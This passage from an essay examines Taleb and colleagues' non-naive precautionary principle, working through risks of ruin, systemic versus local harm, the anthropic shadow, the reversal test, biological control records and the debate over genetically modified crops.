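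Another defence of precaution is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the dangers of a new technology should count for more than the dangers of going without it. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that a government that bans something is also acting, so if the ban does harm, the government has caused it.

### Comparing risks of ruin

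Choosing the option with the lowest total probability of ruin avoids the problem with infinite costs. Suppose existing technologies carry a 0.1 percent chance of ruin every year, and a new one would cut this to 0.01 percent but add a one-time risk of 1 percent when it is introduced. The new technology is more dangerous in the first year, but after about 11 years its total risk is lower. Over 1,000 years, the total risk is about 10 percent with the new technology and 63 percent without it. Anyone who required near-certainty that the new technology was safe would reject it and so accept the higher long-term risk.

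However, a person who followed this rule strictly would have to give up any other benefit, even a cure for malaria, to reduce the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises problems for versions of the principle that can override cost-benefit analysis.

If ruin is treated as a very large but finite loss, its risk can be weighed against a technology's benefits. If ruin means the death of all 8 billion people now alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. A technology with that risk would be worth having if it saved 5 million lives that nothing else could save, but not if it saved 100,000. Someone who also counted 100 billion people who might otherwise live in the future would put the expected loss at nearly 11 million lives and reject the technology in both cases.

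The weakness here is that nobody knows the probability, as Taleb has long complained. If it is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the average loss among people now alive is 8 million lives, and the first decision changes. With fat enough tails, the average loss may not be finite, as in the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about climate change.

A planner can partly account for this by giving bad outcomes extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends paying more attention to worse outcomes, though not only to them, even when the probabilities are known. For example, the planner might treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin as if it were 1 in 1,000. Even with this caution, a large enough benefit can still justify the risk.

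### A threshold of plausibility

A possible loss, even an infinite one, matters only if the threat is credible. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that precaution needs a realistic possibility of harm, not "a far-fetched fantasy". A minimum standard of evidence would rule out the black hole and the punishing god. Steel points out that this standard would not settle Sunstein's objection, because the precaution may also have a harmful effect that meets the standard. People would then have to both take the precaution and avoid taking it.

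The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting strict precaution to cases where four things are true:

1. Nobody knows how likely the possible outcomes are.
2. The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
3. It costs very little.
4. Every alternative might end in catastrophe.

In such cases, Gardiner recommends the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taleb's example of refusing water that might be poisoned fits all four conditions if another glass is available. Gardiner's version cannot contradict itself, because the precaution is safe by definition. Steel objects that this makes the decision too easy. Many rules would give the same answer when safety is certain and requires little sacrifice, so such cases don't show which rule to follow when safety is doubtful or requires a large one. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and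 denies that any single rule can capture precaution, citing the variety of safety practices in navigation.

Steel's solution is to make the precautionary principle adjustable. Each version combines a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended response. Steel adds two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means that people should prefer the cheaper precautions among those that pass this test.

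Suppose a deadly epidemic is spreading, and scientists have a vaccine that passes from person to person but might mutate into something worse. One version of the principle is to avoid any course of action that could plausibly lead to a global catastrophe. This counts against the vaccine, but if the epidemic could plausibly become a catastrophe, it also counts against simply banning the vaccine, so it can't justify the ban. It can consistently support a quarantine if that would stop the epidemic without a comparable danger. If no quarantine is possible, planners could require strong evidence of a danger, not just a plausible one. If the epidemic met that standard and the mutation did not, the principle would favour the vaccine.

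This works better than counting total loss as infinitely bad, because it can favour action as well as restraint. But it also gives planners some room to choose the standard of evidence that produces the answer they already wanted. Steel limits this by requiring precautions to match how plausible and severe the threat is, and by ruling out versions of the precautionary principle that make scientific uncertainty a reason for endless delay. If the evidence of catastrophe is equally strong for acting and for not acting, no standard will separate the two, and planners have to compare the probabilities, however roughly.

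## The rule for deciding which interventions to forbid

Comparing probabilities of ruin is hard when nobody knows them. In their 2014 paper, Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and the complex-systems researchers Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam try to avoid this problem by sorting risks first, so that people weigh costs against benefits only where global ruin is impossible. They call their rule the *non-naive* precautionary principle because they limit it to harm that could spread through a whole system and destroy it permanently.

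For lesser harms, they treat precaution as one consideration among several. They give the example of smoking, where there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, but people could weigh it against other things.

### Two questions and four quadrants

Anyone applying the rule has to determine whether the harm from a proposed action would stay local or spread through the system, and whether the probability distribution of that harm has thin or fat tails.

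| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread through the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | Safe | Safe, but calculate the risks |
| **Fat tails** | Safe with rigorous risk management | Apply the precautionary principle |

Road accidents are local and thin-tailed. A change of the clocks affects a whole country at once, but only mildly. A bursting dam can kill more people than every earlier accident in its valley, but the flood stops somewhere. A new infectious disease can be both extreme and global. (Taleb's 2008 map of statistics also had four quadrants, but he drew it according to whether an event's size mattered, not how far the harm could spread.)

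An action that affects everyone is exempt if its risks are thin-tailed, because ruin is then so unlikely that even large errors in estimating its probability hardly matter. In an illustration by Taleb and colleagues, greater uncertainty raises the chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, a ten-billion-fold increase that still leaves the risk negligible.

The two questions are linked, because harm that spreads tends to produce fat tails. Suppose each of 1,000 farms has a 1 in 100 chance of losing its crop in a given year. If the farms fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year, and the chance that all of them fail together is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If the cause is instead a disease that destroys every farm's crop whenever it arrives, the average is still ten farms a year, but all 1,000 fail together about once a century.

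Barriers can greatly reduce this danger. If the farms form ten isolated groups, and the disease reaches each group independently once a century, the average loss stays at ten farms a year, but the chance of losing every farm in one year drops to 1 in 10²⁰. Taleb and colleagues therefore recommend boundaries that let people experiment while keeping any harm local. Where boundaries are impossible, they want a careful evaluation of the possible global harm before anyone acts.

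A new technology has no record from which to estimate the probability of extreme harm, so people have to infer it from how the harm would spread. In practice, then, once they have judged how the harm would spread, they often don't need to assess that probability separately.

### Who has to prove what

If an action falls in the systemic, fat-tailed quadrant, nobody should take it "in the absence of scientific near-certainty about its safety". Its proponents must supply the proof, and its opponents don't have to prove harm. The best argument for putting the burden on proponents is that developers profit from a product and know the most about it, while everyone else shares the loss if it goes wrong.

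Taleb and colleagues don't put a number on near-certainty, but a disaster-free record would have to be very long to provide it. For example, 95 percent confidence that an action carries less than a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin requires about 30,000 trials without a disaster. Nobody can run those trials on a single planet, because the first disaster would end them.

A developer can instead try to show that the action belongs in another quadrant. *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, a reply to critics, accepts evidence that the tails are thin or that there are no systemic effects as grounds for not applying the rule. For example, a company with a modified microbe might show that it dies outside a sealed tank.

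Near-certainty of safety may be impossible for an intervention that spreads. Taleb and colleagues argue that controlled experiments cannot reveal every consequence of changing a complex system. Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*, write that long-term safety studies of modified crops would have to take place outside the laboratory, and that it is unclear how anyone could do them safely. A developer would then need to release the organism to get the evidence required for its release, so the rule amounts to a ban.

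In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read proposes a more practical standard. He wants very long closed testing of technologies that might spread like an epidemic, and a slow, small-scale start for others that could do harm if used in large quantities, such as new refrigerants. He argues that if manufacturers had used bromine in refrigerators instead of CFCs, they would have destroyed the ozone layer before anyone could respond. A slow start would have given people time to respond even if nobody had foreseen the damage.

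It is also unclear whether near-certainty leaves room for any risk. In The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), an article on a sceptics' website, the neurologist Steven Novella says he would go ahead with an imagined experiment that could lead to cheap, clean fusion power but has a one in a trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. The expected loss among 8 billion people is 0.008 lives, and odds of a trillion to one surely count as near-certainty that the experiment is safe. But Taleb and colleagues also want people to avoid systemic ruin "at all costs", however small its probability, and that would forbid the experiment.

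### Nuclear power

Taleb and colleagues use nuclear power as an example of a dangerous technology that can fall outside the rule. A meltdown can do great harm, but they argue that researchers have studied the risks extensively and that the harm from local use would be much smaller than global in scale. Governments can therefore weigh the costs and benefits of using small amounts. Large amounts might carry an unseen risk, and Taleb and colleagues would invoke the precautionary principle against them. They leave the limit to "direct analysis", as long as the threats stay local.

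Nuclear accidents are "local" only in a broad sense, since fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 spread over much of Europe. The world has more than 400 power reactors, and the authors don't say whether that counts as a small quantity.

Building more reactors would not by itself make the harm systemic. If accidents are independent, like the failures of unconnected farms, twice as many reactors mean about twice as many local accidents. The danger becomes global only if something links the reactors, such as a shared design flaw, or if their waste builds up in one place that everyone depends on. Taleb and his co-authors single out waste, some of which stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years, but they don't estimate how much of it would threaten the whole planet.

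Harm grows faster than the dose, so Taleb and his co-authors would not forbid small amounts of pollution. They also recommend spreading pollution over many substances. If harm grows with the square of the dose, 100 units of one pollutant do 10,000 units of harm, while 10 units each of ten pollutants do only 1,000. This works if the pollutants act independently, but each added substance might be one that is harmful even at low doses. They don't extend the exemption to genetically modified organisms, because a small release can multiply.

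Taleb had been far less confident about nuclear risk in 2011, just after the Fukushima accident. He told O'Keefe (2011), in *What's next for nuclear power*, that Japan's nuclear commission had set a standard of less than one fatal radiation accident per million years. Eight years later, the worst case nearly happened. He concluded that people are "incapable scientifically of measuring the risk of rare events". Yet in 2014 he and his co-authors wrote that nuclear risks have a "known statistical structure" that makes cost-benefit analysis meaningful.

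These positions are compatible if people know the greatest possible damage but not its probability. A government could then be confident that an accident would not end civilisation. It would still need probabilities to weigh the possible harm against the benefits, and in 2011 Taleb thought nobody had them.

Taleb disclosed in the 2014 paper that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body, had paid him to lecture on risk in 2011, after Fukushima. The payment is a reason to check the lenient treatment of nuclear power carefully, though it doesn't refute his argument. His co-author Read seems less lenient. Read and Burnham write that the principle can stop "certainly GMOs and possibly nuclear power", and elsewhere Read lists the nuclear industry among the cases where reasoning like his on climate change applies.

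The choice of quadrant affects whether planners count a technology's benefits. On a podcast hosted by Pethokoukis, the economist Matthew Neidell discussed a working paper on Japan's shift away from nuclear power after Fukushima, in which the researchers report a previously unexplored health benefit of using nuclear power. Planners would count that benefit if they weighed costs and benefits, but not if they put nuclear power under the precautionary principle.

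### The road and the butterfly

Critics often object that nothing is completely safe, so a cautious person would never cross the road. Taleb and colleagues answer that people look before they cross and so avoid most of the danger. Road deaths are also thin-tailed across a population, because a year's total is the sum of many separate accidents.

Read adds that staying at home is dangerous too, for example through lack of exercise. He recommends asking what is safer on balance and admits that this partly brings back risk calculation. Critics of the precautionary principle want the same comparison for larger dangers.

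*Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* also denies that its authors are against progress. It says the rule is meant to allow "a broader class of risk", presumably because people who have excluded ruin can experiment more freely with everything else. It points out that even if most improvements come from new technologies, it doesn't follow that most new technologies are improvements, and it puts the failure rate at 99.9 percent without giving a source. A high failure rate is also a weak reason for a ban, since most failed inventions disappear.

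The objection about scratching one's nose comes from chaos theory, in which a butterfly's wingbeat can set off a distant storm. Taleb and colleagues point to the planet's long survival, and also reply that this kind of chaos is a feature of systems with only a few variables. The Earth has a huge number of small-scale variables for every large-scale one, so a tiny disturbance can affect large events only under special conditions that amplify it.

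They are right not to worry about a scratched nose, but the argument doesn't need such a strong claim about physics. The weather has many variables, yet small measurement errors still ruin forecasts within a few weeks. A simpler reply is that scratching a nose may change which storms occur without making storms worse on average, so it is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one. This reply doesn't excuse every small action. In 1859 a settler released about two dozen rabbits in Australia, and they bred until their descendants overran much of the continent.

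### Who decides what is systemic?

Novella accepts that people should have almost no tolerance for a risk of global ruin. He rejects the conclusion about modified crops because he expects any harm from them to be local and limited. He argues that invasive species can devastate an ecosystem, but that the ecosystem then settles into a new balance. He and Taleb could apply the same rule and make opposite decisions, because they would put the crops in different quadrants.

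Taleb and colleagues also classify some interventions in ways that are hard to follow. They exempt vaccination because they see no systemic risk in it, and antibiotics as long as the scale stays local. But they list resistance among the unintended harms of antibiotics, and resistant bacteria travel between countries. They count modified maize as a systemic health risk because it is in so many foods, yet vaccines also reach billions of people. They seem to use "systemic" both for harm that spreads by itself and for harm that reaches many people from a common source. They could point out that vaccines go through human trials and foods from modified crops do not, but that difference concerns the evidence of safety rather than how harm spreads.

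One of Gelman's readers complained that Taleb gives no method for identifying systemic risks, and that if expert knowledge is irrelevant, nobody can settle disagreements about them. Taleb and colleagues compare biologists to carpenters, who don't learn a gambler's long-run odds by building a roulette wheel. Another reader replied that someone who wants to know whether the wheel is fair should learn how it was built. Both kinds of knowledge matter, because biologists can find out whether an organism survives in the wild, and probability theory helps to work out what follows if it does.

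In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, Forrester also warns that people can misjudge the size of a mistake, so a decision that looks small may be disastrous. People could make the same error when sorting interventions into those to forbid and those to allow. The best defence is that sorting requires much less knowledge than forecasting, because people can often observe whether something reproduces, how far it travels and whether anyone can recall it.

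Mistaking a local risk for a systemic one means giving up a benefit, while the opposite mistake could kill everyone. But this difference doesn't justify forbidding every doubtful case. Taleb and colleagues compare overreacting to a local harm with having dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth.

### How plausible must ruin be?

The rule applies to any "suspected risk" of severe global harm, but Taleb and colleagues don't say how much evidence a suspicion needs. They argue that the rule wouldn't apply to the Loch Ness monster even if it existed, because the harm would be local, but this argument doesn't exclude imaginary dangers with global reach.

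Read discusses the threat of a Giant Pumpkin that takes revenge on the whole Earth. He concedes that no algorithm separates mad threats from credible ones and calls the distinction a matter of "art/judgement". He draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a doubt needs grounds. Nobody has grounds for fearing the pumpkin, so nobody has to prepare for it. Read and Burnham similarly require a "sane possibility" of catastrophe.

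There is a good case for leaving the threshold to judgement, because a numerical one would require probabilities that nobody has. Juries also decide whether guilt is "beyond reasonable doubt" without a number. But a court has a procedure for settling disagreements, in which both sides present evidence and a jury decides, and the rule includes nothing similar. Judgement is enough for the pumpkin, since everyone agrees about it, but people most need a rule for the technologies they disagree about.

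### Spotting the danger without knowing the harm

Taleb and colleagues claim that scientists can tell whether a risk is systemic from how connected the system is, without knowing the specific harm. This is often true. An engineer can see that a ship without internal walls will flood from end to end, whatever makes the hole. Before 2008, an analyst who knew how heavily banks depended on one another could have expected failures to spread, without knowing that they would start with mortgages.

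In both examples, though, people already knew that what spreads is harmful, because water sinks ships and losses bankrupt banks. Connections show only how far something can travel. The internet can carry either a computer virus or a harmless song around the world in a day. For a new organism or chemical, someone also has to give a reason to think it could do serious damage where it spreads.

That reason could be a chain of steps, with some evidence for each. For a modified plant, the steps might be that it survives outside farms, displaces wild plants, and so destroys something that much other life depends on. Nobody would have to calculate an exact probability or predict the exact disaster. The case against the pumpkin would fail at the first step. Critics could then test individual steps instead of arguing about whether the technology is systemic.

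## Why evolved systems are given the benefit of the doubt

People often have to decide about a new organism or chemical before they have evidence for every step by which it might cause harm. In such cases, Taleb and colleagues give the benefit of the doubt to whatever has evolved. They cite the planet's long survival, as they did when dismissing the danger of scratching one's nose, and point out that a new design has no comparable record.

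It takes about 30,000 trials without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the risk per trial is below 1 in 10,000. In general, after n trials without a disaster, we can be 95 percent confident that the risk is below about 3/n, so after a trillion trials the limit is about 3 in a trillion. But this limit applies only to trials of the same kind. Trillions of ordinary mutations are almost no guide to the danger from a giant volcanic eruption, which the Earth has been through far less often.

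### How natural systems contain mistakes

Taleb and colleagues attribute nature's record of survival partly to barriers such as oceans, deserts, mountains and differences in climate, which stop most disturbances from spreading. Even the largest forest fires are small compared with the globe. People have weakened these barriers by carrying species and diseases between continents, so the record comes mostly from a world more divided than today's.

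Natural selection also works slowly. A new variant starts in one individual and becomes common only if its carriers keep reproducing, so a harmful one usually dies out while it is still rare. Human customs can spread in a similar way. Suppose a new building material has a defect that takes ten years to appear. If one family adopts it and the number of users doubles every year, about a thousand families will have it when the defect shows. If a company instead sells it to ten million households in the first year, all of them will have it by then.

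Selection removes variants that harm their carriers, but it can favour ones that harm other organisms, so the effects of nature's innovations are not always local and mild. Around 2.4 billion years ago, bacteria began to change the whole atmosphere by releasing oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time.

Engineers who plan a whole system in advance have to foresee the conditions it will meet. Twenty conditions that may each be present or absent can combine in more than a million ways, too many to test. Taleb and colleagues cite a project to modernise air traffic control that cost $3–6 billion. The engineers gave up without changing any part of the old system because they couldn't evaluate the risks of switching over. The authors prefer small changes that people test in real use, as with the internet, Wikipedia and phone apps.

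These examples support working in small steps, but they are not evidence for favouring evolved things over designed ones, since people designed all three. A small step is also safe only if a mistake stays small, which was not true of the rabbits in Australia.

### The naturalistic fallacy

Critics accuse Taleb and colleagues of the naturalistic fallacy, here meaning the assumption that something is good because it is natural. They reply that they respect nature "for the extent of its experimentation", as they would any very large sample, and do not derive moral conclusions from it. When Sunstein criticises the "false belief that nature is benign", they answer that people can trust nature's record of avoiding ruin without thinking it benign or perfect.

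That is a fair answer to the moral charge, but there is also a factual objection. Evolution selects for traits that help organisms reproduce, not traits that help people live well. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), an essay on genetic enhancement, points out that a capacity for cruelty may have helped our ancestors reproduce. The malaria parasite also has a very long evolutionary record, and it kills more than half a million people a year.

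### The anthropic shadow

People can't find evidence in their own past of a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, such as one that ended all life on their planet. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses its title phrase for such catastrophes.

They imagine an eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years and leaves humans a 10 percent chance of survival. Of 2,000 planets like Earth, 1,000 have the eruption, and people survive on 100 of them. The other 1,000 planets have no eruption. That makes 1,100 planets with people, of which only 1 in 11 has an eruption in its past. With P for the chance of the eruption and Q for the chance of surviving it, the share is

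PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09.

The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the estimate from past frequencies. The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier, and an event that always kills everyone would never appear in anyone's record. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who rely on past frequencies will underestimate such dangers. Astronomers can partly avoid the problem by counting asteroids that are still in orbit, because those have not yet killed any observers.

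Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors will find if the true chance is one half. But real people have to infer the true chance, and their survival is part of the evidence, because life seldom lasts long on dangerous planets.

Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 in each period, and a million calmer ones, where it is 1 in 11. Each eruption again leaves a 10 percent chance of survival. After 11 periods, the numbers are roughly these:

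| | Dangerous planets | Calmer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Life has survived | 1,400 | 391,000 |
| Life has survived, with exactly one eruption | 540 | 38,600 |

Someone who finds that their planet has had exactly one eruption is about 72 times as likely to live on a calmer planet as on a dangerous one, so the observed rate of 1 in 11 is a good guide. About 39 percent of the surviving dangerous planets have had exactly one eruption, against 10 percent of the surviving calmer ones, but very few dangerous planets survive.

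Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk, and people on Earth have the same facts, so they can draw the same conclusion. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, as Thomas acknowledges, but the argument is convincing, and it supports Taleb and colleagues in treating life's survival as evidence.

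Even so, survival can rule out only fairly large risks. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and Thomas defends other researchers' estimate that this supports a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a risk of 1 in 14,000. But if the risk were 1 in 100,000 a year, humans would still have had a 14 percent chance of surviving this long.

### Mass extinctions and changed conditions

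Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that mass extinctions have occurred over the past 500 million years, millions of years apart. The evidence is clearest in the fossils of marine animals, while plants and land insects had comparatively few losses. Scientists do not know how much outside events such as meteor impacts contributed, or how much the loss of some species caused the loss of others. Taleb and colleagues accept that these were fat-tailed events on a global scale, but still describe nature as "predominantly thin-tailed" at the level of the planet.

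Nature's record of survival is much better for life as a whole than for particular species. Some form of life has always survived, but the large dinosaurs died out. A rule meant to protect humanity needs evidence about the survival of particular species.

A long record is also weaker evidence once conditions change. Taleb and colleagues give the example of diseases that pass from animals to people. They argue that a pathogen tends to become less deadly in its usual host, because a host that dies quickly can't infect many others. Despite that long history in other animals, the same pathogen may be far more dangerous in a new host, as when HIV reached humans from monkeys by way of chimpanzees.

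Bostrom and Ord describe a similar problem with human traits. A taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce, but it now contributes to obesity and diabetes. They would trust evolution to have found the best value of a trait only under four conditions:

1. The trait plays the same role now as it did in the past.
2. Its costs and benefits still balance in the same way.
3. Evolution had enough time to find the best value.
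4. The trait serves human well-being in the same way as it served reproduction.

They think the size of the heart relative to the body may well meet all four, but that human intelligence does not. A large brain, for example, needs a lot of energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but is a minor one now. Evolution may also fail to produce an improvement that needs several mutations at once, whereas an engineer can start from the goal and work backwards.

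### A test for bias towards the present state

People tend to prefer whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 percent wanted to keep it, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3 percent wanted to keep it, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable service.

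Their *reversal test* for this bias is to ask someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. Anyone who says yes is claiming that the present level is better than any level close to it. Few levels can be, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were, and they need to explain why they think it is.

Bostrom and Ord accept that a change can be too disruptive to be worthwhile, but they think people easily exaggerate the disruption. A town might oppose any change in its reservoir's water level, for example, because its pipes and docks fit the present level and moving them would cost more than a better level is worth. To check such objections, they suggest a second test, in which a chemical in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain and a safe gene therapy exactly makes up for the loss. Years later, the chemical starts to disappear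 while the therapy's effect remains, so people will become more intelligent than they were originally. Nobody would add more of the chemical to prevent that. If people would welcome higher intelligence when it arrives this way, the difficulty of adjusting to it can't be a good reason to refuse it in the first place.

Taleb and colleagues could pass the reversal test without claiming that nature is at its best, because their argument is about risk. They think people know less about the dangers of a new state than about those of the old one. Bostrom and Ord reply that unknown consequences may also be unexpectedly good, so uncertainty favours the present state only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. The losses are larger where the response is concave, so favouring the present state on these grounds requires a reason to think it is.

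The presumption also applies only to systems with a long record. If factories have polluted a river for thirty years, the pollution is part of the river's existing state, but that state did not evolve, and its short record is no reason to preserve it.

### Removing causes of harm

Taleb uses the term *via negativa*, Latin for "the negative way", for removing a cause of harm instead of adding a remedy. He and his colleagues think that adding something to ward off a threat is "almost guaranteed" to have unforeseen consequences. If a drug gives a patient headaches, for example, a doctor should consider stopping the drug before prescribing a second one for the pain.

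The advice to remove things makes most sense for recent additions, because taking one away returns the system to conditions it has already survived. It does not justify every removal. Hunters killed the sea otters, and kelp forests disappeared as a result.

Sometimes people can remove a cause of harm only by adding something else. The smallpox virus was deadly, but it was also natural and long established. The vaccination campaign that eradicated it was a human intervention that put a new substance into hundreds of millions of people.

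### The medical cases

*Iatrogenics* is harm done by a treatment that was meant to help. Taleb and colleagues list 18 examples, including these:

| Treatment | Purpose | Unintended harm |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Sedative | Severe birth defects |
| Diethylstilbestrol | Prevent miscarriage | Cancer in daughters exposed in the womb |
| Vioxx | Relieve arthritis and period pain | Heart attacks |
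| Lobotomy | Treat mental disorder | Loss of personality and intellect |
| Encainide and flecainide | Correct irregular heartbeat | More deaths |

They write that each of the 18 passed the best available testing before wide use, and that only long experience under many real conditions reveals such harms. The first claim can't be true of the whole list, which also includes hospitalisation and "obsessive hygiene". The heart drugs are a counterexample to the second. Doctors prescribed them because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and the evidence that they increased deaths came from a placebo-controlled trial. The trial detected this harm because it measured deaths, not just heartbeats, so some harms stay hidden only because nobody has measured the right outcome.

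Most doctors would also keep using several of the treatments on the list. Antibiotics have bred resistant bacteria and acetaminophen can damage the liver, but both do much more good than harm when people use them properly. The list is evidence that well-meant treatments can have serious side effects, which few people would dispute, but not that treatments usually do more harm than good.

### Why famous cases don't give a failure rate

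Outside medicine, too, each side can choose its own examples.

| Intervention | Aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cane toads in Australia, from 1935 | Eat beetles in sugar cane | Did not control the beetles; spread widely and poisoned native predators |
| CFCs | Replace toxic or flammable refrigerants | Damaged the ozone layer |
| Lead in petrol | Stop engines from knocking | Poisoned people, above all children |
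| Smallpox eradication | End the disease | No natural case since 1977 |
| Screwworm eradication | Protect livestock from flesh-eating maggots | Cleared the fly from North America and most of Central America; since 2023 it has spread back into Mexico |

Three of these five interventions failed, but the 60 percent failure rate is meaningless because they were listed for their dramatic results. People rarely write about the many interventions that did a little good or had no effect. The rate also depends on which examples are picked, since the first three all failed and the last two both succeeded.

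Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all the attempts. If doctors had tried 100 treatments, 18 harmful ones would be 18 percent, but if they had tried 10,000, 18 would be only 0.18 percent.

Hand-picked cases can still help explain how harm happens. Countries could stop using CFCs and leaded petrol once they knew about the damage, although CFCs stay in the air for decades and lead stays in the soil. The toads, however, kept breeding after people stopped releasing them.

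### The record of biological control

*Biological control* is the use of a natural enemy, usually an insect, brought in to attack an invasive weed or pest. It is one of the few kinds of intervention in nature for which researchers have tried to count every attempt. Pulling up weeds by hand would be closer to via negativa, but it is often impossible over large or remote areas, and weedkillers also do damage.

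Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, reviewed 457 species, most of them insects, released against weeds by 2008. Sixty of them, or 13.1 percent, attacked plants other than the intended weed. Such attacks occurred after 122 of 1,517 releases, or 8 percent. The rate fell from 14.8 percent for releases up to 1960 to 5.3 percent for those between 1991 and 2008.

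Most of these attacks did little lasting damage. Some insects ate most of the weed and then fed briefly on nearby plants. Others spread to related plants but could not persist there without the weed. About a third of the attacks were sustained, meaning the insects could live on the other plant indefinitely. Hinz and colleagues found that only two species, both weevils that eat thistle seeds, could reduce whole populations of native plants. They estimated that fewer than 1 percent of releases had severe effects.

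The benefits were more common. EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises a worldwide analysis of 1,555 releases against 175 weeds, in which 65.7 percent of the weeds came under some degree of control. Insects released against other insects have done less well. By 2010 people had made 6,158 such introductions, of which about a third led to established populations and about a tenth gave satisfactory control. Most attempts failed because the introduced insects died out.

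Careful testing before release seems to work, at least when the target is a weed. Hinz and colleagues classed 62 cases of attack as unpredicted, and in 58 of them nobody had tested the plant that was attacked. In the 1960s, researchers tested one of the thistle weevils on only one native thistle. Trials were good at predicting what an insect would eat, but what a new species will do to an ecosystem is a much broader question.

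The counts probably understate the harm. Hinz and colleagues could include only recorded attacks, and they suspect that monitoring is weaker in Africa and Oceania. They also left out indirect effects. For example, gall flies released against knapweed in North America at first did little to the weed but became plentiful food for other animals, which disturbed the local ecosystem.

Some of the worst cases come from the control of animals rather than weeds. Worldcrunch reports that the rosy wolfsnail, a predator introduced to Hawaii in the 1950s, drove some native snails to extinction. A low rate of severe harm still matters when the harm is permanent, and even a rate of half a percent would mean five severe cases in every thousand releases.

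Borders don't stop released species either. Of the 457 species in the weed review, 67 later spread to other countries on their own or were carried there by accident. One was a moth released on Caribbean islands in 1957 to eat native cacti. It later reached Florida, perhaps on nursery plants, and now threatens a critically endangered cactus there. The governments that approved the release had no authority over Florida, and nobody there had agreed to the risk.

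None of the 1,517 releases against weeds led to a global disaster, but by the 3/n rule that shows only that the risk per release is below about 1 in 500. No one would accept a 1 in 500 chance of global ruin to get rid of a weed. The insects' diets are stronger evidence of safety. A beetle that can develop only on a few related plants may wipe out those plants, but it will starve before it can destroy a continent's vegetation.

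## The case against genetically modified crops and the replies

Farmers spread a crop deliberately, and often fast, whereas insects released against weeds have to spread by themselves. US farmers planted herbicide-tolerant soybeans on 17 percent of their soybean land in 1997 and 68 percent in 2001. These soybeans were *genetically modified* (GM) to carry a bacterial gene that lets them survive glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. The other common modification uses a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) to make a plant produce a protein that kills certain insects. A *transgene* is a gene that people have moved from one species to another.

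*The Precautionary Principle* (2014) mainly targets GM crops. Taleb and his four co-authors classify them as a systemic, fat-tailed risk and call for "severe limits" on them.

### The argument for severe limits

Taleb, Read and colleagues argue on ecological grounds that GM plants can breed with wild relatives, and that nobody can then separate the engineered genes from the wild population. Because plants multiply, whereas radioactive fallout decays, even a small release might have large effects. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), a reply to a microbiologist, they add that a GM plant, unlike an invasive weed, has no home region where it lived for ages without destroying its surroundings.

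*Monoculture*, the planting of a single crop over large areas, makes any hidden fault more dangerous because it would appear in many fields at once. The fault would also reach most people. By 2014, GM varieties made up almost 90 percent of US maize and 94 percent of US soybeans, and manufacturers put maize into processed foods as syrup, oil, starch and meal.

On this view, traditional breeding is another slow process in which farmers catch mistakes early, dropping a bad variety before it spreads far. Engineered seed can cover most of a country's fields within a few years, as the soybeans did.

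Taleb and his co-authors don't think safety tests can make up for the lost time. Regulators consider what scientists know about the added protein, but a new gene might also disturb the rest of the plant's chemistry or change how farmers spray.

Critics point out that Europeans brought potatoes and tomatoes from the Americas without an environmental disaster. Taleb and his co-authors answer that people had developed those crops gradually, and that a few harmless introductions prove no more about safety than surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette. They also claim that any harm from the new crops would have stopped their spread. That is a poor argument, since Australia's rabbits did enormous harm and kept spreading. The same reasoning would also defend GM crops, because farmers could drop one that turned out badly, as Daily Maverick's *Why Nassim Taleb’s anti-GMO position is nonsense* notes.

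Critics of GM crops are right that a clean record proves little. Farmers have grown the crops on a large scale for about 30 years without a global disaster, but by the 3/n rule, that shows only that the risk of such a disaster is below about 10 percent a year. A good defence therefore has to rest on what biologists know about plants, genes and diets.

### Do engineered genes spread?

The microbiologist Trevor Charles asked for evidence that GM plants "spread uncontrollably", and Taleb and colleagues cited a worldwide survey of escaped transgenes in reply. Daily Maverick calls the claim false because breeders choose traits that suit farms and few crops do well in the wild, but the claim is true of some plants and false of others.

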